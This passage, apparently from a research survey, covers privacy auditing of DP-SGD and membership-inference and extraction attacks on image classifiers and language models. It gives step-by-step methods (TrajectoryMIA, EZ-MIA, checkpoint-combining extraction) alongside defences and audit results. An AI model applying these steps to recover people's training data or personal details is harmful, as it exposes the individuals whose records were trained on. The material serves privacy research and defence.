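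Another approach is to predict the leakage from the simple case of a linear loss. Gradients then don't depend on the weights, so the final model is just a sum, as in the example without shrinking. *It's Our Loss* (2024), by Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai, cites the exact result for this case. In units of the clipping limit, a record shifts the sum by the number of batches that include it, and the noise has a variance of Tσ² after T steps. For 1,000 steps, a 1% chance of joining each batch and σ = 1, the average shift is 10 and the standard deviation of the noise is about 32. Steinke and colleagues (2024) proposed this calculation as a heuristic for any model whose intermediate versions stay hidden. It predicted the results of their audits well, but they also built artificial examples in which it underestimates the leakage, so it isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

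In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai proved that no such guarantee can cover all losses. The proof constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate models together. It does not show how close ordinary networks come to this worst case.

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot tested whether hiding intermediate models protects the data in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. Their auditor knows the starting weights, the other records and the batches, but sees no intermediate model. Before training, it picks one weight and plants a gradient of the maximum permitted length that affects only that weight. After training, it checks how far the weight has moved. In a large network, the genuine gradients spread over so many weights that they barely disturb the chosen one. For a network with only 68 weights, the auditor had to simulate training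 first and pick a weight that the real data would hardly move.

They trained 5,000 models for each audit. When the planted gradient was included in all 250 steps, the measured ε matched the theoretical one on CIFAR-10, for both a small convolutional network and a ResNet. Hiding the intermediate models therefore guarantees no extra protection for a record that training uses at every step. The arithmetic is the same as in the simple sum above, where both attackers had a ratio of 1.

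When the gradient appeared only in every fifth of 1,250 steps, or every 25th of 6,250, the audit's estimate was below the theoretical ε, and the gap was larger in the longer run. Noise from the steps in between accumulates and hides the canary. In the simple sum, inserting a canary in every fifth of 500 steps gives the hidden-state attacker a ratio of 0.45 instead of 1, and inserting one in every 25th of 2,500 steps gives 0.2.

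This could still be a limitation of the attack, because the planted gradient didn't affect the genuine records' later gradients. Cebere and colleagues therefore let the auditor design the loss as well. The canary, if included, appears only in the first step, where it shifts a single weight by C. The auditor places a ridge in the loss at C/2. If the noisy weight lands above the ridge, all later gradients push it up as hard as clipping allows, and if it lands below, they push it down. If the batches are large relative to the noise, these pushes outweigh the later noise, and the final weight reveals as much as the first step did. With small batches, the noise sometimes carries the weight back over the ridge, and the measured leakage falls, but it levels off above zero, whereas with a convex loss it would keep falling towards zero.

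| Audit or construction | What the auditor sees | What the auditor chooses | Measured ε compared with theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversary Instantiation*, strongest attack | Every model | Data, batch order and settings | Equal |
| *Tight Auditing* | Every model | Gradients | Nearly equal |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, full datasets | Output of the final model | Starting weights and one record | 5.0 to 6.5 out of 10 |
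| *It's Our Loss* | Final model | Loss function | Equal |
| Cebere and colleagues, every step | Final model | Gradients | Equal |
| Cebere and colleagues, every 5th or 25th step | Final model | Gradients | Lower |
| Cebere and colleagues, first step only | Final model | One gradient and the loss function | Equal for large batches, lower for small ones |

The last row also matters for deletion requests. One proposed way to make a model forget a record is to continue noisy training without it until later steps hide its influence. Cebere and colleagues conclude that this can't guarantee complete deletion for neural networks.

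### Whether weights reveal more than the loss

Most earlier hidden-state audits looked only at the final model's loss on the canary, although the released weights contain much more information. Sablayrolles and colleagues had argued in *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) that the loss is enough. They assumed that training picks the final weights at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the total loss on the training set. Under this assumption, adding a record multiplies the probability of each possible set of weights by a constant and a factor that depends only on the loss on that record. An attacker trying to tell whether the record was in the training set therefore needs only that loss and a threshold suited to the record, and gains nothing from inspecting the weights.

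In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024), Suri and colleagues disputed the assumption because stochastic gradient descent doesn't choose weights from that distribution. Using a more accurate description of the algorithm, they found that the best attack does need the weights. Their own attack combines the record's gradient with the curvature of the loss, which requires a lot of computation for large networks.

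The experiments somewhat support Suri and colleagues' position but don't settle the question. The attack by Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr became more accurate when it used gradients as well as the model's predictions. But LiRA, which uses only the model's output, later did far better than earlier attacks, so a good statistical test can matter more than extra access. Cebere and colleagues measured much more leakage from one weight than from the loss, but they also replaced the mislabelled image with a planted gradient, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of reading the weights from that of the stronger canary.

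### How far to trust worst-case audits

Researchers disagree about whether planted gradients are evidence of real risk. Cebere and colleagues defend their method by arguing that DP-SGD's privacy guarantee covers any sequence of gradients within the clipping limit. They consider finding a record that produces the sequence a separate problem. They cite research on altered pretrained models in which a suitable record does produce a gradient concentrated almost entirely on one weight, but concede that such a record is unlikely to steer all later gradients as their designed loss does.

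Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, reviewed 45 papers on auditing and argued that the attacker is assumed to be strong partly for mathematical reasons. The theory assumes that developers release every intermediate model, because nobody knows how to prove a good general bound without that assumption. A real attacker can usually add only a record, and audits limited to this are mostly loose. Modi and colleagues go further and call planted gradients often unrealistic. A developer can rule them out by computing all the gradients and publishing no checkpoints.

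Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. A developer who promises patients a particular ε has to cover the worst case, and for neural networks that means counting every step as if its result were public. An audit that plants records gives a better estimate of what an outsider could learn from one released model. That approach is a poor fit for federated learning, where participants compute their own gradients and receive many intermediate models. An attacker among them has exactly the powers that Modi and colleagues exclude.

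The theoretical ε is also uncertain. The usual formula assumes that each record enters each batch independently at random, but many programs shuffle the data and divide it into batches of equal size. Modi and colleagues note that researchers often apply the formula to shuffled training anyway, where it is only a heuristic. Annamalai and colleagues name the lack of a tight analysis for shuffling as one of the main obstacles to better audits.

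### Filtering out the records most at risk

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues proposed treating the measured ε as a target for developers to lower. Their method adds a filter to DP-SGD:

1. Whenever a record is in a batch, compute a score for it. The default score is the largest entry in its clipped gradient.
2. After each pass through the data, rank the remaining records in each class by their latest scores.
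3. Drop the few with the highest scores from the rest of the training, by setting their gradients to zero.

A canary usually has a strange image or a wrong label, which gives it a large gradient. The filter tends to drop it before the model learns it.

The filter leaves the theoretical ε unchanged even though it chooses records using private data, because each record's score depends only on that record and on the current model, which DP-SGD has already protected with noise. Suppose the records in a dataset score 9, 7, 5 and 3, and a canary would score 10. If the filter drops the top two, it leaves 5 and 3 without the canary, and 7, 5 and 3 with it. The two datasets still differ by one record, so the next step of DP-SGD protects that difference as well as before. Modi and colleagues proved this in general for training methods that treat records the same way regardless of their position in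 the dataset. The proof would not work for a score that compared each record with the average of its batch, since one canary could change the scores of all the others.

Each audit used 200 models trained with a canary and 200 trained without one, all from the same starting weights. The auditor sees the final model's loss and can insert an image into the training data, but cannot insert a gradient. The table shows the results for a small convolutional network with a theoretical ε of 10.

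| Canary | Data | Measured ε without filter | Measured ε with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to mislead the model | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image altered to mislead the model | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image with a wrong label | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image with a wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |

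The filter dropped 8% of the MNIST training set and 10% of the CIFAR-10 set, and test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each of these experiments. Accuracy fell most on the purchase data at ε = 10, from 87.7% to 83.1%.

Modi and colleagues also tried to design an image that would evade the filter. They simulated training repeatedly and adjusted the image to keep its gradient below the cut-off. The filter then took as many as 17 passes on average to drop the image, instead of about 6, but training lasted 100 passes. In a full audit, the measured ε for the designed image was 1.96 without the filter and 0 with it.

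In another test, they trained without any privacy noise and used an attacker who sees only predicted labels. This attacker had broken HAMP, an earlier defence that hides how confident a model is but leaves memorised records in it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker found 28.5% of the mislabelled canaries in a model with HAMP and 0.95% in one with the filter.

The filter is less effective against large groups. When Modi and colleagues planted 500 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, the filter removed about three quarters of them, but the measured ε for the whole group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67.

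The filter gave no protection against planted gradients. In one test the attacker watched a separate training run to learn the filter's cut-off, then planted 500 copies of a gradient just below it. The measured ε for the group was 27.26 with or without the filter. In another test the attacker planted 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction. The two groups cancel exactly (500 × 1 = 600 × 5/6). Without the filter, the measured ε was 4.43. With it, the measured ε rose to 27.26, because the filter dropped the larger gradients and left the other 600 with nothing to cancel them.

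These figures don't violate the guarantee of 10, which covers one record, not a group. The value 27.26 is the highest this audit can return with 200 models of each kind, so the attacker classified every model correctly. The cancelling attack depends on group sizes that suit the filter's settings. With groups of 10 and 5, the filter removed both and the measured ε was 0. Modi and colleagues couldn't reproduce the attack with planted inputs instead of gradients, because they couldn't control the size of each gradient throughout training. The filter consistently caught only about 1% of those inputs, too few to upset the balance.

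The near-zero results also need care for a statistical reason. Auditors commonly take two shortcuts to get high values of ε from a few hundred models: they choose the best threshold on the same models they use to measure ε, and they assume that the two groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Modi and colleagues used both shortcuts in their main results, and showed that neither is valid in general. Cebere and colleagues also chose their threshold on the models they measured, and argue that this is not a problem because differential privacy holds against any choice of threshold. The guarantee does hold for any threshold, but choosing the best of many can still make a chance result look like leakage. This risk is smaller in their audits, which used 5,000 models each, than in an audit with 400.

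When Modi and colleagues set aside half the models to choose the threshold and dropped the bell-curve assumption, the measured ε without the filter, for a blank image at a theoretical ε of 10, was only 0.18 on MNIST and 0 on CIFAR-10. With so few models, a strict audit barely detects the canary even without the filter, so failing to detect it with the filter is weak evidence that the filter protects the data. The looser method also varies between experiments. For a blank image on CIFAR-10, it measured 0.46 without the filter in one experiment and 0.43 with the filter in another. The evidence is better on MNIST, where an audit with 1,000 models measured 4.01 without the filter and 0.09 with it. A strict version with half the models set aside measured 0.89 without the filter and 0 with it.

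Dropping the records most at risk may expose others, which earlier researchers called the privacy onion effect. In the example with scores, the record that scores 7 stays in training only if the canary is present and gets dropped instead. Modi and colleagues checked all the other MNIST training images in 1,000 models and found that none was as exposed after filtering as the canary had been before filtering.

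The filter also removes unusual but genuine records. Modi and colleagues tested it on coloured digits, where most even digits were red and most odd digits blue. When 0.5% of each class had the other colour, the filter removed all of those images and about 1% of the rest. At 5%, it removed between a fifth and a quarter of the minority images in one class and slightly more than a quarter in the other, and the model became less accurate on minority images. Without the filter, a canary from the minority was easier to detect than one from the majority, with a measured ε of 1.15 compared with 0.04. Knolle and colleagues found the same pattern among patients with rare kinds of medical record, so a hospital that used this filter would probably protect its most exposed patients but train a model that works less well for people like them.

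## Attacks that use a series of checkpoints (2022–2026)

Someone who downloads an open model's saved checkpoints sees less than a full-state attacker but more than a hidden-state one. They might have a hundred checkpoints from a run of a hundred thousand steps. They can't separate individual updates, but they can measure how well the model predicted a given record at each checkpoint. Unlike model versions from before and after a data change, these checkpoints all come from one run on one dataset.

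Two records can end with the same loss after very different histories. The losses in this table are invented:

| Record | Epoch 1 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 60 | Epoch 80 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Non-member | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A member and a non-member can both have a very low loss at the end of training, and an attacker with only the final model can't tell them apart. The non-member may be an easy picture, which the model classified well once it had learned roughly what the class looks like. The member may be a hard one, whose loss fell slowly as the model trained on it in every epoch. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in a real classifier. Among records with a final loss below 0.02, members had higher losses than non-members during training.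 The model stopped changing its prediction after 35.4 epochs on average for these members and after 26.1 for the non-members.

### Imitating the checkpoints

The attacker in that study has no checkpoints and can only query the finished model for its probabilities. To imitate the training run, the attacker uses distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. The attack, called TrajectoryMIA, has four steps:

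1. Collect data similar to the target's training set and split it into two parts. Train a shadow model on half of the first part and keep the other half as known non-members.
2. Query the target with the second part and train a new model to return the same probabilities, saving a copy after each epoch. Do the same for the shadow model.
3. For each record in the first part, compute the loss on every saved copy of the distilled shadow model and on the shadow model itself. Train a small network to tell from these losses whether the record was in the shadow model's training set.
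4. Compute the same losses for the record under attack, using the target and its distilled copies, and give them to the network.

The main test used CINIC-10, a set of 270,000 small images in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, TrajectoryMIA found 5.3% of members, at least six times as many as any of five earlier attacks that also used at most one shadow or reference model. LiRA found 5.0%, but with 256 shadow models. The conditions suited TrajectoryMIA because the target had overfitted, with 97% accuracy on its training images and 61% on new ones, and the attacker had 220,000 images for distillation. With 20,000 images for distillation, the attack found only 1.8% of members.

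Liu and colleagues never tested the attack with real checkpoints of the target, so their results don't show how much real checkpoints would improve it. The distilled models don't train on the record under attack. Their losses probably reflect in large part how hard the record is for any model of this kind, which LiRA also estimates from its shadow models. In the closest experiment, the attack network was trained on losses from the shadow model's real checkpoints but was still given distilled losses for the target. The true-positive rate fell to 2.8% because the two kinds of loss sequence didn't match. An attacker with real checkpoints of both models would not have this mismatch.

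*SeqMIA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) kept the distillation but changed how the attack analyses the results. TrajectoryMIA's network is not designed to use the order of the losses, and shuffling them hardly affected its performance. SeqMIA uses a recurrent network, which processes the values in order and can detect patterns such as fluctuation. In the last ten epochs of one classifier's training, the loss changed by less than 0.01 for almost every member, but by more than that for over half of the non-members. SeqMIA also tracks other measures, such as the model's highest probability and how spread out its probabilities are. The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% for VGG-16, a common image network.

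| Input to the attack network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses without their order (TrajectoryMIA) | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Several measures without their order | 3.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Losses in order | 6.8% | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| Several measures in order (SeqMIA) | 12.0% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The order of the losses clearly matters, but the size of SeqMIA's advantage over TrajectoryMIA is uncertain. Li and colleagues also ran TrajectoryMIA on CINIC-10 with the type of network used in its original test, and it found 0.38% of members, compared with 5.3% in that test. They used a different target model, trained without data augmentation, which classified only 47% of new images correctly.

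DP-SGD with an ε of 6 cut SeqMIA's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 12.0% to 0.17%, but halved the classifier's accuracy, from 76% to 38%. Clipping without noise reduced the true-positive rate to 0.76%, with an accuracy of 58%. Another defence, adversarial regularisation, is meant to make the model's outputs on members and non-members look alike. In one test, it raised SeqMIA's true-positive rate from 6.9% to 24.6%. Li and colleagues think this is because the defence involves the members more heavily in training.

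### Finding exposed records from the training log

Developers have the real losses, so they don't need to imitate them. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, use these losses to predict which training records an attacker could identify. They note each record's loss once per epoch and score the record by the interquartile range of its losses, which is the 75th percentile minus the 25th. The invented member above scores 1.9 − 0.3 = 1.6, while a training record as easy as the invented non-member would score 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.12. The most exposed records tend to be outliers that the model finds hard at first and eventually memorises.

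In the main test, on 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images, LiRA could identify 2,435 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Of the 250 images with the highest interquartile range, 92% were among those 2,435, compared with about 10% for a random choice. The method needs no shadow models. If training uses altered copies of the images, the developer has to run the originals through the model once per epoch, but this still takes much less computation than training one shadow model. A list of 250 can't include more than about a tenth of the vulnerable images, so the method is better at finding the worst cases than at certifying that the rest are safe.

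### Early checkpoints as a reference

LiRA trains shadow models to find out how a model behaves on a record it wasn't trained on. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) replaces the shadow models with neighbours, which are similar images that weren't in the training set. The attacker takes neighbours from test data or generates them with Stable Diffusion, then fits a normal curve to the model's scores on them. If the model's score on the record is far above what this curve predicts, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training set.

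Neighbours that differ too much from the record are a poor guide to how a model that wasn't trained on the record would treat it. But if a neighbour is too similar and the model has memorised the record, the model will be unusually confident about the neighbour too, which hides the difference the attacker is looking for. To avoid this, Rita and colleagues score the neighbours on an early checkpoint and the record on the final model. The early checkpoint has learned what the classes look like but hasn't yet memorised individual images, so the attacker can use closer neighbours.

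The next table gives true-positive rates for generated neighbours at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. RelaxLoss is a defence without a formal guarantee. LiRA here is the offline version.

| Training | Data | Neighbours on final model | Neighbours on early checkpoint | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| No defence | CIFAR-100 | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| No defence | CINIC-10 | 70.8% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
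| DP-SGD | CIFAR-10 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| DP-SGD | CIFAR-100 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 13.9% |
| DP-SGD | CINIC-10 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| RelaxLoss | CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| RelaxLoss | CIFAR-100 | 86.6% | 84.6% | 98.3% |
| RelaxLoss | CINIC-10 | 57.1% | 53.7% | 78.5% |

Most of the improvement over a plain loss threshold comes from the neighbours. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, the threshold found 23.4% of members, and the early checkpoint added about two percentage points to a gain of nearly sixty. A checkpoint helped most on CIFAR-100 with neighbours from the test data, where it raised the share of members found from 74.9% to 99.0%, but the threshold alone found 99.3%. With RelaxLoss, the checkpoint made two of the results slightly worse.

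The rates are high partly because the targets were canaries with wrong labels, which a model can fit only by memorising them. Rita and colleagues also reported the best result over many generator settings and chose the checkpoint that revealed the most. Both choices require knowing which canaries were in the training set, which an auditor may know but an outside attacker doesn't. Rita and colleagues recommend the early-checkpoint version mainly for internal audits, because the auditor controls training and can save checkpoints with no extra effort, while outsiders rarely have access to them.

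An early checkpoint is a good reference because it leaks little about membership. Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, measured this by running the membership attack of Nasr and colleagues on a small classifier of handwritten digits every ten epochs. The attack's accuracy rose with training but did not clearly exceed the 50% expected from guessing until epoch 90. Against the last layer of a trained model, the attack was right 64.5% of the time.

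Other attacks don't need memorisation and work earlier in training. Mazzone and colleagues reconstructed a recognisable face from a face-recognition model after only a few epochs. Their attack recovers what a class looks like, and in face recognition each class is a person. Attempts to infer a property of the training photos also succeeded from the start, but for one layer accuracy ranged from 53% to nearly 100% between training runs. A checkpoint that is safe from membership inference can therefore still reveal a person's face or a property of the training photos.

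### Extracting text from several checkpoints

The best evidence on real checkpoints comes from language models. The open Pythia models come in several sizes, each with 154 checkpoints, and all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) took 100,000 passages from the first 100,000 training steps and used only checkpoints saved after that, so that every checkpoint had been trained on every passage. The attack gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a passage and succeeded if the model produced exactly the next 50.

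Later checkpoints generally reproduced more passages than earlier ones, but each missed some that others reproduced. Counting a passage as extracted if at least one checkpoint reproduced it raised the extraction rate to more than 1.5 times that of a single checkpoint. The gain was similar for OLMo, with 11 checkpoints. Smaller models likewise reproduced some passages that larger ones didn't. An attacker who varied two things, such as the checkpoint and the prompt length, extracted two to three times as much as with one model and one prompt. Removing duplicates from the training text lowered extraction rates, but combining attacks still raised them.

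The study also tested the attack on 2,000 items of personal information from the training text. The model received the sentence up to the item, and the attack succeeded if the item appeared in the next 100 tokens. The best single set-up recovered 22.16% of the items. Several model sizes together recovered 30.97%, and several checkpoints together recovered 33.07%, about 220 more items than the best single set-up.

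These figures measure what an auditor with the training text can confirm. Adding a checkpoint can never lower the combined rate, because one correct answer counts as a success however many wrong ones come with it. A real attacker who gets ten different phone numbers from ten checkpoints still has to work out which one is right. Combining checkpoints added little when More and colleagues tested whether a whole dataset had been part of the training text, although combining prompts of different lengths gave stronger evidence.

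### When language models memorise and forget

Checkpoints differ in what they reveal partly because models forget. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of models built for studying memorisation, with passages inserted into the training data at known points. The models' memory of passages inserted 256 times improved with each new batch of copies, peaked after the last one and then decayed. Models given the inserted text only early in training remembered less of it at the end than models given it late.

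A final model can give a misleading picture of forgetting. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) followed documents through 69 checkpoints from three OLMo 2 runs and found that most of the signal from each document disappeared after its initial peak. Yet in the final model, a document placed early in training was about as detectable as one placed late, which would suggest that the model forgot nothing over 45 billion tokens. The late documents were more recent, but they had arrived when the learning rate was low and so had left weaker traces to begin with. The checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart, and the first measurement came on average 495 updates after the model saw the document. The true peak must have been higher, so the model forgot more than the measurements suggest.

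A checkpoint saved soon after the model was trained on a document can therefore reveal more about that document than the finished model does. Some of what a model memorises persists, however. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examined Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and found that the mechanisms for reproducing memorised text form mostly early in training. A shared mechanism appears in the first layer during the first 10,000 steps, and later training mainly refines and maintains existing memories.

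Nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, lists this as an open problem. Repetition and recency only partly explain which passages are memorised, and a 2023 attempt to forecast memorisation from smaller or partly trained models was not accurate enough. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports some progress for fine-tuning. Memorised sequences often had a very low loss from the start or a loss that fell unusually fast early on. In four of the datasets, between 39% and 78% of the memorised sequences showed this fast drop.

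In Pollock and colleagues' study, by contrast, the most exposed images had a high loss that took many epochs to fall. The two studies measure different things. A model can reproduce a passage that it already predicted well before fine-tuning, so reproducing it is weak evidence that it was in the fine-tuning data. Membership inference works best on records that the model would have predicted badly without training on them.

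### Whether to publish checkpoints

Few developers publish intermediate checkpoints. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes their scarcity as a major obstacle to research on pretraining and relies mainly on OLMo 2, which has a comprehensive series. The forgetting experiment needed intermediate checkpoints because the final model alone supported the wrong conclusion. Such research is also directly useful for privacy. According to *Position*, developers could use a theory of memorisation to decide when in training to introduce sensitive data.

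The case for publishing checkpoints is strong for Pythia and OLMo because their developers also released the training text. An attacker who wants personal information from that text can search it directly, so the additional extraction from checkpoints does little harm. The measured increase matters more as a warning to developers whose data are private. If a hospital's language model behaved like Pythia, publishing its checkpoints could expose 50% more items than publishing the final model alone, and outside researchers could learn much the same about training from an open model.

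Publishing only the early checkpoints would not be a safe compromise. They reveal little about membership by themselves, but an attacker can compare the final model with them, and some other attacks work on them directly. More and colleagues suggest shuffling the training text and cutting it into different sequences for each model, but did not test this. Doing so might make models of different sizes harder to combine in an attack, but the checkpoints of a single run would still share one training history. It would also remove the fixed data order that makes Pythia useful for research.

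Developers who train with DP-SGD can publish checkpoints without weakening the privacy guarantee. Others can run their audits during training, save each record's loss and delete the checkpoints they no longer need. The loss logs are also sensitive, since they list the members and show which are easiest to identify, but they are much less useful than the weights for extracting text.

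## Pretrained weights as a baseline for attacking fine-tuned models (2022–2026)

When a developer fine-tunes an open base model, an attacker can download it and use it as the "before" version. Attackers who targeted successive releases of a private model could get a "before" version only by keeping an old copy. The attacks described here use a public base model that nobody has tampered with.

An attacker can use the base model to measure how hard a record was to predict before fine-tuning. Suppose record A has a loss of 2.0 under the fine-tuned model and 2.1 under the base model, while record B has losses of 3.0 and 4.2. B is the better guess for a record in the fine-tuning data because its loss fell by 1.2, which means that the fine-tuned model gives each of its tokens a probability about 3.3 times higher on average. A was already easy to predict, and its loss fell by only 0.1. An attacker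 who looked only at the fine-tuned model would choose A instead, because its loss is lower.

The base model serves as the reference here in place of LiRA's shadow models, so the attacker doesn't have to train anything. It is a cruder reference, because it usually hasn't trained on data like the target's. Fine-tuning on medical notes lowers the loss on medical notes in general, including those outside the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Shailesh K (2026) fine-tuned a small model separately on six kinds of text. The average loss fell by 2.19 to 2.75 on members and by 1.39 to 2.12 on non-members. The attacker therefore has to judge whether a record's loss fell more than it would have if the model had trained only on other text of the same kind.

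### Clinical notes and GPT-2

Early tests had suggested that language models trained on medical notes leaked little about those notes. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) suspected that this was because the tests relied on the loss alone. They attacked ClinicalBERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words in the records of 46,520 hospital patients. Their reference was PubMed-BERT, a similar model trained on biomedical texts but not on those records. Comparing the two models raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.90, and the share of members found at a 10% false-positive rate from 15.6% to 79.2%. At the same false-positive rate, they found every patient in the training data when they combined all of each patient's notes.

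Two months later, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues used pretrained GPT-2 as the reference for its fine-tuned copies in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022). They wanted to know how leakage depends on which weights fine-tuning changes. The table compares models that predict new Wikipedia text about equally well. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model and serve a similar purpose to LoRA.

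| What fine-tuning changes | Weights changed | Members found at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 124.4 million | 19.2% |
| The output layer | 38.6 million | 81.6% |
| One of the 12 blocks | 7.1 million | 20.8% to 22.6% |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 million | 16.8% |
| Smaller adapters | 0.9 million | 15.2% |

Random guessing would find 10%, so apart from the output layer the differences are small. Changing all the weights leaked much less than changing only the output layer, so the number of weights changed isn't what matters most. In a second test, the researchers planted 50 copies of the phrase "the secret number is 940955" in each dataset and measured how highly the model ranked that number among all six-digit numbers. The results were less consistent. On emails from the energy company Enron, the larger adapters exposed the number more than training the output layer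 did. No method made the number reliably extractable.

They also found a stage of fine-tuning in which the model's predictions of new text had stopped improving but not yet begun to worsen, while the attack kept finding more members. A developer could stop before this stage with almost no loss in prediction quality. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, object that the attack misses many members, so studies using it may underestimate how much a model has memorised.

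### LoRA and the published base model

Weak attacks led some researchers to conclude that LoRA protects the fine-tuning data because it trains so few parameters. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that their studies made little use of the base model. This model is especially easy to identify for LoRA because a LoRA file works only with its base model, so the file's documentation normally names it.

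They fine-tuned three models, GPT-2 XL, Pythia (2.8 billion weights) and Llama-2 (7 billion), on news articles (AG News), conversations with chatbots, and medical exam questions. They stopped after three epochs, when the models still did well on new text. They then ran existing attacks with and without subtracting the base model's score. On Llama-2, subtracting it raised the loss attack's AUC from 0.65 to 0.71 for the news articles but only from 0.60 to 0.61 for the exam questions. The best attack uses the tokens that were least likely under the model, taking into account how likely the alternatives were. Subtracting the base model's score raised its AUC from 0.69 to 0.78 on the exam questions.

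These improvements are modest, and AUC doesn't measure how many members an attacker could identify with confidence. The base model helped less when the target had overfitted. After ten epochs, the best attacks on Llama-2 had an AUC close to 1, and on the chatbot conversations the attacks without a reference did better than those with one.

Two changes to training reduced the leakage with little harm to the model's performance, though neither guarantees privacy. Dropout of 95% of units lowered the best attack's AUC by up to 0.154. When Ran and colleagues used LoRA to adapt only the layers that compress each block's intermediate results, the best AUC on the news articles fell from 0.765 to 0.585, while Llama-2's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about new text, rose only from 1.098 to 1.110.

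### Looking only at the model's mistakes

All these attacks except the last average over a whole text. In January 2026, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, showed that most of the signal is in the tokens the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Their attack, EZ-MIA (EZ for "error zone"), works as follows:

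1. Run the text through both models and record the log-probability that each assigns to every token that actually comes next.
2. Keep only the positions where the fine-tuned model's most likely token is not the correct one.
3. At each of these positions, subtract the base model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's.
4. Add up the increases, add up the decreases, and divide the first total by the second.

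A high score suggests membership. If the changes are +0.9, −0.2, +0.3 and −0.2, the increases add up to 1.2 and the decreases to 0.4, so the score is 1.2 / 0.4 = 3.

The reason is that a gradient step raises the model's raw score for the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and 0.9 for one with a probability of 0.1. Training therefore changes badly predicted tokens the most, and many of them are still not the model's first choice afterwards. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the correct token had moved up the ranking at 69% of error positions in members and 52% in non-members. Where the model predicted correctly, the figures were 32% and 28%.

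The choice of positions matters more than the formula. In a smaller test, the attack had an AUC of 0.895 on positions with incorrect predictions and 0.797 on positions with correct ones. Replacing the ratio with the share of errors that showed an increase raised the AUC slightly, from 0.895 to 0.904.

The main experiments used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members for each dataset, in passages of 128 tokens. XSum is another collection of news articles. The first three columns of results give the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the last gives the share found by EZ-MIA at 0.1%.

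| Model and fine-tuning | Data | Loss alone | Loss minus base model's loss | EZ-MIA | EZ-MIA at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full | Wikipedia | 4.1% | 5.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-2, full | AG News | 2.0% | 2.0% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-2, full | XSum | 5.5% | 14.7% | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-J, LoRA | Wikipedia | 1.7% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-J, LoRA | AG News | 2.1% | 3.1% | 42.6% | 5.7% |
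| GPT-J, LoRA | XSum | 1.8% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama-2, LoRA | Wikipedia | 1.7% | 2.5% | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama-2, LoRA | AG News | 1.6% | 3.8% | 46.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama-2, LoRA | XSum | 1.9% | 5.5% | 17.6% | 4.3% |

The simple subtraction from the example with records A and B raises an attack's average success but identifies few members with confidence. On AG News it was hardly better than guessing, which would find 1% of members. EZ-MIA uses the same two models and needs one pass through each.

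The attack works better on some text than on others. On the Enron emails, which are closer to private data than encyclopedia articles, it found only 1.7% to 3.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, although its AUC was between 0.72 and 0.89. In another test, short passages caused many of the false alarms because they contain few errors to average over. More fine-tuning data also weakened the attack. On a LoRA model trained on Wikipedia text, the AUC fell from 0.87 with 10,000 members to 0.72 with 250,000.

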